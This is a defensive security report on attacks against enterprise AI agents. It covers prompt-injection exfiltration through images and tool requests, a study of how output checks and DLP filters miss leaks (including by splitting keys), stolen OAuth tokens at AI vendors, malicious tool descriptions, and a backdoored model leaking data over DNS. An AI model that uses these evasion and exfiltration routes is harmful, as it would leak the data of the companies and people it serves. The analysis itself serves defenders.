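Microsoft had anticipated hostile images and converted Copilot's answers into plain text that a browser wouldn't act on. But it converted each answer only once it was complete, and the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. The browser had already sent the image request by the time the safeguard took effect.

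The Content Security Policy again blocked the attacker's server but permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search by image fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser sent Bing the attacker's address, and when Bing's servers fetched it, the email title was recorded in the attacker's log. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-42824, is dated 4 June. It classes the flaw as "Critical", marks it as not exploited and says Microsoft had already fixed it without any action by customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports CVSS scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because SearchLeak needed a click. If no click is needed and Microsoft's other settings are unchanged,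 the CVSS formula gives exactly 7.5, which may explain the disagreement. Both scores measure how severe a successful attack would be, not how likely one is.

### What a check on the agent's reply misses

Many safeguards inspect the text that an agent shows its user. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested how much these safeguards miss. They built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and placed a secret key in its prompt. In each test, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained an instruction, presented as a routine connection check, to request a certain web address with the key inside it.

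The researchers hid the instruction in one of four places: the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. No request reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages.

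In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked entirely normal. The data left through a tool request that the user never saw, so a check that read only the replies would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

The 88% rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable current products are, because Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by using minimal instructions and putting the key in plain view. They suggest that more capable models might be easier to exploit because such models follow instructions better, but they tested only one model.

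They also tested each defence 30 times against the simplest version of the attack. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced leaks from 100% to 67%. Marking the web page as untrusted data made no difference on its own, and combining the two measures reduced leaks to 57%. A list of permitted domains, which the software enforces after the model has made its request, stopped every leak. This was an easy test, however, because no company would have permitted the attacker's domain.

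### When a permitted destination becomes an exit

Egress control restricts where a system may send data, most commonly through a list of permitted destinations. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SearchLeak all got past such a list by sending data to a domain on it. Data sent to a permitted domain can still reach an attacker if the domain has changed owners, as in ForcedLeak, or if the service forwards requests, as Teams and Bing did. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exit.

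Some permitted domains host content for anyone who opens an account. Salesforce's policy at the time of ForcedLeak allowed images from any address under Amazon's cloud domain, where an attacker can rent storage and log each request, so the expired domain may not have been the only route for stolen data. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the whole Google Docs domain as its example of an address to trust, although anyone can create documents there. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* warns against entries that cover sites with user-generated content, and recommends permitting images from a domain only where the company needs them.

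OpenAI's agents open a link automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains its exact address, as Gend's *AI agent link safety* explains. Otherwise, the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link. An address with a stolen email title at the end is almost certainly new, so it fails the check even on a reputable domain. An attacker could still publish ordinary pages, wait for them to be indexed, and then make the agent visit the ones that spell out the data. Sixty pages, one for each possible digit in each position, would be enough to leak a six-digit security code.

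Another option is to remove links and images from the agent's replies. Salesforce's software now replaces any address that isn't on the trusted list before the reply appears in its web application. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a stricter setting that blocks every image and clickable link. Blocking every image would have stopped the image requests in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, provided the filter recognised every way of writing an address. A filter based on a trusted list would have stopped them only if the list left out the Teams service and the expired domain. SearchLeak shows that the removal also has to happen before the browser displays anything. PromptArmor also points out that filtering replies doesn't stop the agent's tools from sending data without displaying it.

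### Inspecting the data itself

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software examines what is leaving and blocks anything that looks sensitive. Lan and colleagues tested two simple versions. One blocked addresses containing words such as "password" or "secret". The other looked for values that seemed random, as passwords and keys often do, using a measure called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the value's characters that are the same letter, digit or symbol, and the sum runs over each different character. The filter blocked values longer than 10 characters with H above 4.

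No data got out with either filter on, but the result is hard to interpret. The agent attempted a leak in only 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, yet a filter that acts after the model has written its request gives the model no obvious way to know about it. The paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, would also have passed the entropy filter. It has 20 characters, of which two appear three times each and 14 appear once, so

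H = 14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3) ≈ 3.85.

Splitting the key makes detection harder still. A four-character piece such as "SECR" contains none of the forbidden words, is too short for the entropy filter to examine, and can't score above log₂ 4 = 2. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting defeats simple DLP. They didn't test the filters on split keys, but the rules as written would let the pieces through. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Requests reached the attacker in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 for whole keys. Their figures for how much each request revealed are doubtful, because they report sensitive data in the first request in 26% of split runs but in the first three requests in only 16%, which is impossible under their own definition.

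More sophisticated DLP could compare several requests or recognise a company's own documents. A harder problem would remain in accounts payable, where the same information can be proper in one email and stolen in another. A supplier is entitled to see the prices in its own contract, but software that only recognises prices can't distinguish an email to that supplier from one to a competitor. It would have to identify which supplier each price belongs to and who controls the receiving address, or track where each piece of data in the workflow came from.

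Masking avoids part of this problem by replacing sensitive values with placeholders before the model sees them. PromptArmor describes Salesforce settings that can do this for names, email addresses and international bank account numbers, among other data. Salesforce says in an undated privacy FAQ that masking is "currently disabled for Agentforce", so a customer would have to check whether the settings apply to its agents. Masking would be useful to the invented company because the agent can schedule a payment to the account on file without seeing the account number, which ordinary software can insert afterwards. The agent needs to read prices and order details, so those would remain exposed.

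### What the company gives up

People rely on these exits. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when Salesforce introduced its trusted list, administrators had to add each outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. The invented company would face similar choices about its own exits.

| Exit | How the company could restrict it | What it would lose |
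|---|---|---|
| Images and links in the agent's replies | Remove them all before display | A clerk's one-click access to the invoice or contract behind an answer |
| Outgoing email | Send only fixed messages, to the address on the supplier's record | Individual answers to suppliers' questions |
| Web pages | Allow only the official company register | Checks on a supplier's own website |
| Payment reference | Have ordinary software fill in the invoice number | Notes that explain a part payment |
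| Fields that suppliers can see on the form | Stop the agent writing to them | Automatic updates to suppliers' details |

Of these exits, email would be the most disruptive to restrict, because settling suppliers' queries is half of the agent's job. The agent could draft free-form answers for a clerk to send, but this would restore some of the manual work. Limiting the agent to known addresses would be less disruptive and would stop it writing to strangers, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into a real supplier's mailbox, or a dishonest supplier who wanted a competitor's prices.

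Even fixed messages can leak a little data if the agent chooses which one to send. With two messages, "received" and "on hold", a deceived agent could answer one yes-or-no question per email. Extracting an eight-digit account number this way would take 27 emails, since there are 100 million possible numbers and 2²⁷ is the first power of two above that.

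## Why do agents' accounts hold more access than the work requires, and what has followed?

Blocking the routes by which data leaves a company does not change what an agent is allowed to do inside it. At the invented company, the accounts-payable agent needs to read only one supplier's record to check an ordinary invoice, but the agent's service account could change the bank details of all 800 suppliers. That breaks the rule of least privilege, that an account should have only the permissions its current task needs. The rule is much older than AI agents, and organisations broke it with ordinary bots too. Agents make it harder to follow because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will choose.

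### Two ways an agent gets its authority

An agent can act under its own service account. An administrator creates the account, gives it permissions in each system, and stores its password or key where the agent's software can use it. The agent has the same permissions no matter who sends it a request. If everyone in the invented company can send requests to the accounts-payable agent, a trainee can do anything through it that the finance director can.

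The other way is for the agent to act as a particular employee, with an access token. With OAuth, the agent's software usually sends the employee to the sign-in page of the service it will use, such as email. The service lists the permissions the software is requesting, called scopes, and the employee accepts them. The service then issues a token, which the software attaches to every request. The employee's password never reaches the agent. Access tokens often expire within hours, but many services also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.

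A token of this kind should allow only what both the user and the scopes allow. If U is the set of actions open to the user and S is the set the scopes cover, the agent's permissions are

U ∩ S.

Suppose the invented company's finance manager can read supplier records, change the bank details in them, approve payments and read the payroll. If the agent's token covers only reading and editing supplier records, the agent can change bank details but can't approve payments or read the payroll. A clerk who can only read supplier records could grant an agent the same scopes, but that agent still couldn't edit the records.

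Running an agent on a user's token is safer than using a broad service account when the user is junior, but it gives much less protection when the user is senior. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, the agents could read a confidential ticket because an administrator had started the conversation. An agent that Microsoft's Copilot Studio starts automatically has no user who started it, so it relies on its builder's credentials and whatever access they permit.

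Neither arrangement limits the agent's access according to who wrote the text it is reading, so a stranger's email can lead the agent to use any permission the service account holds, or any in U ∩ S. With a service account, the logs keep the agent's actions separate from those of employees. With a user's token, they can list a payment under the name of an employee who never saw it, unless the system also logs which application used the token.

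### How the excess builds up

Much of the excess access is granted for convenience. An administrator who wants the project to work has a reason to grant too much, because a missing permission makes a task fail and draws complaints, while an unneeded one causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. The administrator could list the operations in a fixed script by reading its code, but can't do the same for an agent that the company bought to handle exceptions.

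Many systems also offer only coarse permission settings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of overly broad access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In accounts payable, the invented company might want its agent to correct suppliers' postal addresses, but the accounting program might have a single permission for editing supplier records, which would also cover bank details and telephone numbers. A clerk phones the supplier to confirm any change of bank details, so an attacker who first got the agent to replace the supplier's number would receive that call.

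Shared credentials combine the permissions of several agents. Suppose the company runs three agents, each needing six permissions that the others don't, and saves time by giving all three the same account. Each agent now has 18 permissions, 12 of which are unrelated to its work. Staff can't tell from the log which agent did what. Changing the key interrupts all three agents, so staff will probably put it off. Agents also use keys and tokens to identify themselves to each other, and the agencies warn that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them between agents or store them badly. An attacker can then impersonate a trusted agent without deceiving a model.

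An agent can also acquire access that nobody meant to give it. Administrators usually grant permissions in named bundles called roles, such as "finance staff". If an agent has that role and someone later adds payroll access for the human staff, the agent gets it too. A token that lets an agent act for a user can also provide more access after the user is promoted, if its scopes are wide enough to cover the new duties. The agencies list unintended role inheritance among the causes of what they call privilege compromise, in which an agent has more access than its function requires.

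Accounts also keep access after the work that required it has ended. The audit of the US General Services Administration's bots found that the agency had failed to withdraw access by its own deadline for nearly everyone assigned to its retired bots. Even an agent in daily use needs some of its permissions very rarely. Suppose the invented company's suppliers change banks ten times a month and each update takes the agent a minute. The agent needs permission to change bank details for 10 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 0.02% of the time, but its service account has that permission all month.

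Withdrawing a permission may not take effect immediately, either. Some systems check what an agent may do when it starts and then reuse that decision. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and connects to an outside scheduling component that nobody has properly reviewed. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent's stored authorisation lets it use sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

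The agencies illustrate these problems with scenarios and give no figures for how many agents have excess access. The audit's figures show that organisations neglect ordinary bots' accounts, but they do not show whether agents' accounts are worse.

### How a minor tool comes to approve payments

The agencies' hypothetical example of a procurement agent shows several of these failures in sequence. An organisation gives the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them. An attacker who controls a minor tool can approve payments through the procurement agent.

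The compromised tool seems low-risk, and no alert goes off when the attacker uses it to reach the agent's privileges. Rating the tool by its own permissions would understate the risk, since it may never have had permission to pay anyone. The rating should reflect what the agent can do after receiving something from the tool.

The scenario does not specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the payment system, but two routes are plausible. A tool returns its results to the model as text, and the guidance notes elsewhere that tools can send back "potentially arbitrary instructions". A compromised currency converter could return an exchange rate followed by a request to approve an invoice. This is indirect prompt injection from inside the organisation's own software, and it works only if the model follows the request. Alternatively, if the tool runs with the agent's access token, the attacker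 could copy the token and send requests straight to the payment system. This route does not involve the model, so an ordinary bot with the same token would be just as exposed.

Both routes leave misleading logs. An entry for a fraudulent approval might record the time, the procurement agent's account, the invoice number and the fact that the system allowed the action. These details would be accurate, since the account had permission and did approve the payment, but the entry would not show where the request came from. To find that out, an investigator would need records of the tool's output or of the machine that used the token.

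Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help much, because this agent normally approves payments. The same approval would stand out more if it came from an employee's account that had never approved a payment before. The agencies similarly say that detection tools tuned to normal activity can miss stolen agent identities until something confirms an anomaly.

The scenario combines many weaknesses, and a real company might have another safeguard, such as a bank that requires a second signature. It mainly shows how far the damage can spread from one tool. The damage can spread further if other agents trust the procurement agent, since they may order goods or update accounts because of a false approval, without the attacker contacting them.

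### BodySnatcher: using an agent platform as someone else

A flaw in ServiceNow, the platform for internal requests, could give an attacker an employee's permissions without any planted text. According to its official record, CVE-2025-12420 (MITRE, 2026), the flaw, known as BodySnatcher, could let someone who had not signed in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found both this flaw and the separate agent-discovery behaviour that ServiceNow defended as intended.

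This was a failure of authentication, the step where a system establishes who is making a request. Access rules apply after that step, so if ServiceNow had wrongly accepted a stranger as an administrator, a rule reserving an action for administrators would not have stopped the stranger from performing it.

ServiceNow scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 under version 4 of the CVSS scale. The score was high partly because an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without an account, special obstacles or any action by a victim. ServiceNow also rated the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems connected to it.

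The agents' contribution is harder to determine. MITRE lists two affected products, Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API, which lets other software communicate with ServiceNow's chatbot. MITRE's record classes the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which suggests that excess access was part of the problem along with the failed identity check. An agent able to edit records would let an impostor change them easily through a chat message. But MITRE's record doesn't separate what an attacker could do through an agent from what impersonation alone would have allowed, so it doesn't show that AI made the flaw this severe.

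If an impostor posing as an administrator used an agent, the role masking that ServiceNow later required would have limited them to the agent's approved roles. It wouldn't have restricted anything the impostor did as the administrator without an agent.

ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts in October 2025 and supplied fixes for other customers to install on their own systems. The flaw's record became public on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked exploitation as "none", so no theft was known at that point, but it judged that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. Customers who hadn't installed the fix were still at risk.

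### The Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. An internal AI tool was involved in the preparations for the theft, and a co-CEO later said that broad access granted for such tools might have contributed. How much the tool mattered is still uncertain.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, said the company had initially found that an attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to enter a service container, an isolated environment in which software runs, and submit unauthorised withdrawals. This first explanation did not involve AI. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys that control its wallets, but thieves don't need the keys if they can get the exchange's own software to sign the transfers.

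A fuller incident report followed on 3 November, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives its chronology. In June, an engineer on the wallet team used a search engine to find a developer tool and downloaded a compromised copy. Binance noticed the infection, gave him a new computer and reset his passwords and keys, but the attackers had already learned what he was responsible for and who his colleagues were.

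They next approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company contacted him on a recruitment site. After several interviews, one of them a video call with a supposed chief executive, he received a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

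Some summaries give the AI tool a larger role than this chronology supports. Constantin opens by writing that the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, and Betz (2026) similarly writes in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* that they used a fake interview and the tool to steal the money. In the detailed account, however, the tool helped them reach two developers' systems, and a script with stolen credentials moved the money.

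Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, makes the same distinction. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements of the attack as a poisoned package manager (a program that installs software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal says. In this reading, the attack was new because the victim had AI that the attacker could use. Segal calls the hack the first large incident in which the danger from a company's own AI tools appears in the public record.

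Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so Segal stands to gain commercially from concern about fake interviews. But Segal's main advice doesn't depend on that product. It is to run a recruiter's code on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary simulated computer) and never on a work laptop. That would have been good advice before LLMs existed, which fits the view that this was mostly an ordinary intrusion.

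EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-CEO, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during that year's AI push and would tighten employees' access to sensitive information again. Staff would get only the information their jobs required, and three outside security companies would carry out audits. In the remarks EconoTimes reports, she did not say that the looser permissions had caused the theft.

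InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Yahoo Finance report, says that Yi He suggested the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted during the introduction of internal AI tools, though the final technical cause was still unknown. This is weak evidence about the cause, because an executive raised it only as a possibility and the claim was passed on through several outlets. The article is better evidence that Binance relaxed its access rules to make AI tools easier to adopt, because EconoTimes also reports this.

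The excess access could also have been in more than one place. Employees or the AI tool may have had too much, or the permission to deploy software may have been too broad for reasons unrelated to AI. Restricting the tool would have fixed only the tool's own excess access.

These reports also do not explain what the tool did on 20 October. It might have changed something on the developers' machines, or only found information that helped the attackers get in. The attackers might have deceived it with a prompt, or typed requests into a program the engineer was already signed in to. In the last case there would be no prompt injection to detect, because the requests would have come from a genuine employee's account.

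Whether the tool gave the attackers new powers depends on whose authority it used. Suppose a thief in the invented accounts-payable department takes over the laptop of a clerk who can read supplier records but not change them, and asks the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. If the agent uses its own service account, the change goes through, and the thief has gained a power the laptop alone did not provide. If it uses the clerk's token, the accounting program rejects the change. On the finance manager's laptop, the thief could make the change without the agent, so using the agent would save some time but add no access.

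## What happens when the AI vendor or workflow platform is itself breached?

A company that carefully restricts its own agents can still lose data if an attacker breaches a vendor that stores its access tokens. Suppose the invented company buys its accounts-payable agent from a vendor that needs two tokens, one for the mailbox and one for the accounting program. If the vendor has 300 customers with two tokens each, it stores 600 tokens. An attacker who breaches the vendor gets all 600, instead of the two they would get by breaching the invented company.

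Vendors keep tokens so that their software can work when the customer isn't signed in. In a blog post for the security company Averlon, Agarwal explains that an application connected to Google stores each user's access and refresh tokens on its own servers. A website can protect passwords by storing only a scrambled version, which is enough to check what someone types, but a vendor has to send the original token with every request. It can encrypt the tokens, but its software must be able to decrypt them, so a thief who controls that software may be able to as well.

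A thief with a copied token doesn't need a password or a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, because the employee completed those steps when granting access. The thief's requests also bypass the agent, so they never reach its filter for planted instructions, and a rule in the agent's software that large payments need approval has no effect unless the accounting program enforces it too.

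### How one sign-up exposed Vercel's customers

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had reached its internal systems through Context.ai, which makes AI agents. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company released a self-service office product in June 2025 whose agents could create documents and act in users' other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Agarwal describes as accepting every Google permission the application requested. Context.ai's developers therefore determined how broad the grant was, within the limits of the employee's own access.

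The security company Trend Micro traces the breach to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions, infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired a forensic firm, informed one customer and shut down both the environment and the product. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The shutdown did not cancel those tokens, because Google accepts a token until it expires or someone revokes it.

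The attacker apparently used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, its email and document service. According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into their Vercel account. Neither company explains how a token led to control of the whole Google account. One possibility is that it let the attacker read email and intercept sign-in links for other services.

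The attacker moved from the employee's Vercel account into an internal environment and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings an application reads when it runs, such as its database password. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back later, and the attacker obtained variables without that mark. Vercel's name for these, "non-sensitive", is misleading because it reflects only which option the customer chose. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database passwords among them as exposed and to replace them. Deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, because a stolen database password still works on the database.

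Vercel reported that the breach affected a limited subset of customers, and later found a small number of additional accounts, but it published no total. It also confirmed that the attacker had not altered the software packages it publishes for other developers. Altered packages could have spread the damage much further. The security company Wiz describes the incident in *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* as a double supply-chain attack, since the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel, which was not a Context.ai customer, and then through Vercel to reach Vercel's customers.

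### The Drift thefts

A similar theft eight months earlier may have affected far more organisations. Salesloft, which sells sales software, owned an AI chat agent called Drift that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers breached Salesloft and stole Drift's access and refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

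Google threat-intelligence researchers Larsen, Lin and McLellan (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attacker first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in each database, then exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The researchers believe these credentials were the main goal. Support cases are a plausible place to find them, since people sometimes paste passwords into requests for help.

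The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

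The attackers in the Vercel breach and the Drift thefts used valid tokens and did not need prompt injection. An ordinary chat program or document editor with the same tokens would have been just as useful to them. AI mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to create the connections. The Drift customers had connected a business product, while the Vercel employee had signed up for a tool that Vercel had not bought, so different controls could have helped in each case.

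### Flaws in the workflow platforms

An attacker can also get stored credentials by exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a company's workflows. n8n, for example, connects services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases to AI models and stores the credentials for each. Many organisations run it on their own servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* quotes the security company Cyera describing a shared n8n server as "a single point of failure".

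That flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, according to the Singapore government alert *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (CSA Singapore, 2026). It let a stranger without an account read files on the server through certain workflows built on web forms. A separate n8n flaw let an attacker with an account run any code with n8n's own privileges. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added this second flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have already used and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*.

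Many n8n servers lack such fixes. Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, scanned the public internet in July 2026 and found 113,926 n8n servers (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). It could read the version number on 89% of them. Of those, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months out of date. A version number does not prove that an attack would work, because some flaws need particular settings, but Censys got almost the same percentage after excluding those flaws.

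Attackers have exploited similar products. In September 2026 they used a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, that let strangers run code on Langflow servers (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*). The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) describes attackers probing for credentials. Langflow's developers fixed two more critical flaws in version 1.13.0, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Attackers also targeted Node-RED, an older tool for connecting devices and services, and tried to install a Linux bot and hidden web pages for sending commands to the server (Arghire, 2026, *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks*).

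ServiceNow, the platform affected by the BodySnatcher impersonation flaw, disclosed four more flaws on 27 August 2026 and rated three of them 10 out of 10. According to ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026), one could let someone who had not signed in run code on the platform and read or change its data. Another could let someone who had not signed in create or change data and gain higher privileges. The third was an SQL injection in the sorting clause of a database query. Query parameters normally can't protect a column name there because they can hold only values, so programmers have to check the name against a fixed list. The fourth flaw, rated 8.7, could let an attacker's code escape the restricted area where the platform runs scripts.

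Although the affected product is called the ServiceNow AI Platform, none of the flaw descriptions involves a model. The flaws matter to AI workflows because agents and their data sit on the same platform, and because the three highest-scoring flaws are rated as highly damaging to connected systems. ServiceNow assigned these scores itself. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) notes that the US standards institute, NIST, now analyses only some flaws, so no second assessment existed when the article appeared. ServiceNow knew of no malicious use of the four flaws. On 24 September it disclosed five more, two of them rated 9.3, according to Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026).

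Evidence of attacks on ServiceNow is mixed. The company Defused reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw disclosed in July, but later said the activity it had captured matched a security firm's published demonstration. The National CIO Review's *ServiceNow Responds to Security Issue After Unauthenticated Access Reports* says that someone used an earlier flaw to query data in some customers' systems from 2 June 2026, although ServiceNow thought this might have been security research. ServiceNow had received a confidential report of a similar problem on 22 April and fixed it on 5 June, 44 days later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow had initially classed the problem as non-urgent.

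### Tools and models from strangers

A company can also install the attacker's software itself. In January 2026, attackers published add-ons for n8n that posed as legitimate integrations, and Censys found that at least eight of them collected credentials while workflows ran. The workflows gave the add-ons these credentials in normal operation, so the attackers did not have to deceive a model.

A malicious tool for an agent may have less access. Its code can send away whatever the agent passes to it, but it usually can't read the rest of the agent's prompt. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attacker could get the agent to pass that information to the tool. The paper focused on the tool's name and description, which the agent's model reads when deciding which tool to use and what data to send.

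Jia and colleagues trained an LLM to write these names and descriptions. It generated several candidates at a time, and the researchers added each to the tool list of a simulated user with an invented task and conversation. They scored a candidate highly if the agent chose the tool and passed it data that closely matched the user's private context. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs, to improve the next round of candidates. They also used patterns from earlier attempts to guide later ones.

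The resulting descriptions present the tool as a normal first step in any task and the extra information as necessary for a correct result, so they don't need to order the agent to reveal anything. In accounts payable, a currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes, but its description could suggest that an accurate rate also requires the full invoice and the correspondence with the supplier. An agent that relied on this description would send both to the tool's developer.

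The method extracted users' requests, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. It did much better than six existing attacks that Jia and colleagues adapted for comparison, and it still worked when the victim's agent used a different model from the one in training. Detectors that examined names and descriptions did not provide enough protection. Models trained to resist manipulation were harder to attack, but they often became worse at choosing legitimate tools. Stopping the tool from reading the agent's files doesn't help, because the agent sends it the data. However, the experiments start with the malicious tool already installed, so they don't show how often an attacker could persuade a company to install one.

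The model can be malicious too. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) altered the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model. The altered model behaved normally in ordinary chat, but when it had a tool for running computer commands, it secretly sent out a password-like value through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of domain names. It did so in all 20 trials in which its instructions were meant to prevent this. In separate tests, the value still leaked from a network that allowed only DNS lookups, but restricting lookups to approved domains stopped the leak. The invented accounts-payable agent has no tool for running commands, so this attack would not have started there.

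### Which controls would have interrupted each case?

| Case | Control most likely to have interrupted it | Control unlikely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | An administrator's consent before an employee connects an application | Formal vendor review, because Vercel was not buying the product |
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens that work only from the vendor's network | Administrator consent, because customers meant to connect Drift |
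| n8n and ServiceNow flaws | Fast installation of fixes | Administrator consent |
| Malicious n8n add-ons | A list of approved add-ons | Short token lifetimes, because the add-ons ran repeatedly |
| ContextLeak | An approved tool list that also limits what data each tool receives | Automatic screening of tool descriptions |
| Tampered weights | Approved model sources and restricted DNS lookups | Instructions to the model |

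Administrator consent means that employees can't connect an outside application to company accounts until an administrator agrees. Context.ai, which has an interest in sharing the blame, says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee's broad grant. The grant did take effect, so no setting can have blocked it. An administrator might still have approved the product, particularly if colleagues were asking for it, but could have insisted on fewer permissions. Requiring consent makes staff wait for tools they want to try, and administrators who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought.

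An organisation needs an inventory of its existing connections, showing which applications hold permissions, who granted them and whether anyone still uses them. SecurityBrief UK reports that AI tools often stay connected long after employees set them up, and that central security teams rarely see them. An inventory could have revealed the Vercel employee's grant before the theft. It also lets a company check quickly whether it is affected after a breach. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other organisations could search for it, and warned that the application's hundreds of users might be affected.

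Short lifetimes for access tokens would have helped less than expected, because the Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. With a one-hour limit, a script could easily have made the roughly 288 exchanges needed to keep access from 8 August until the revocation on 20 August. The exchange often also requires the application's secret, but an intruder on the vendor's servers may be able to copy that too. Limiting the refresh token's lifetime would do more, but employees would have to reapprove the connection each time it expired.

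Restricting a token to the vendor's network addresses would probably have stopped much of the Drift theft. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses linked to the attack, 18 of them exit points for Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Salesforce could have rejected requests from those addresses even though the tokens were valid. This protection fails if the attacker sends requests from the vendor's own servers, and it takes more work to maintain when a vendor changes its addresses often.

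Revoking the tokens ended the Drift thefts, but only after at least ten days of access. When Context.ai found an intruder in March, it didn't know that anyone had stolen tokens. Revoking every user's token then might have prevented the Vercel breach, provided the attacker had not yet used the Vercel employee's token. A vendor that finds an intruder can't easily rule out token theft, so it is safer to revoke all the tokens and make users reconnect. Revocation can't recover data already taken, and any passwords in that data keep working until someone changes them.

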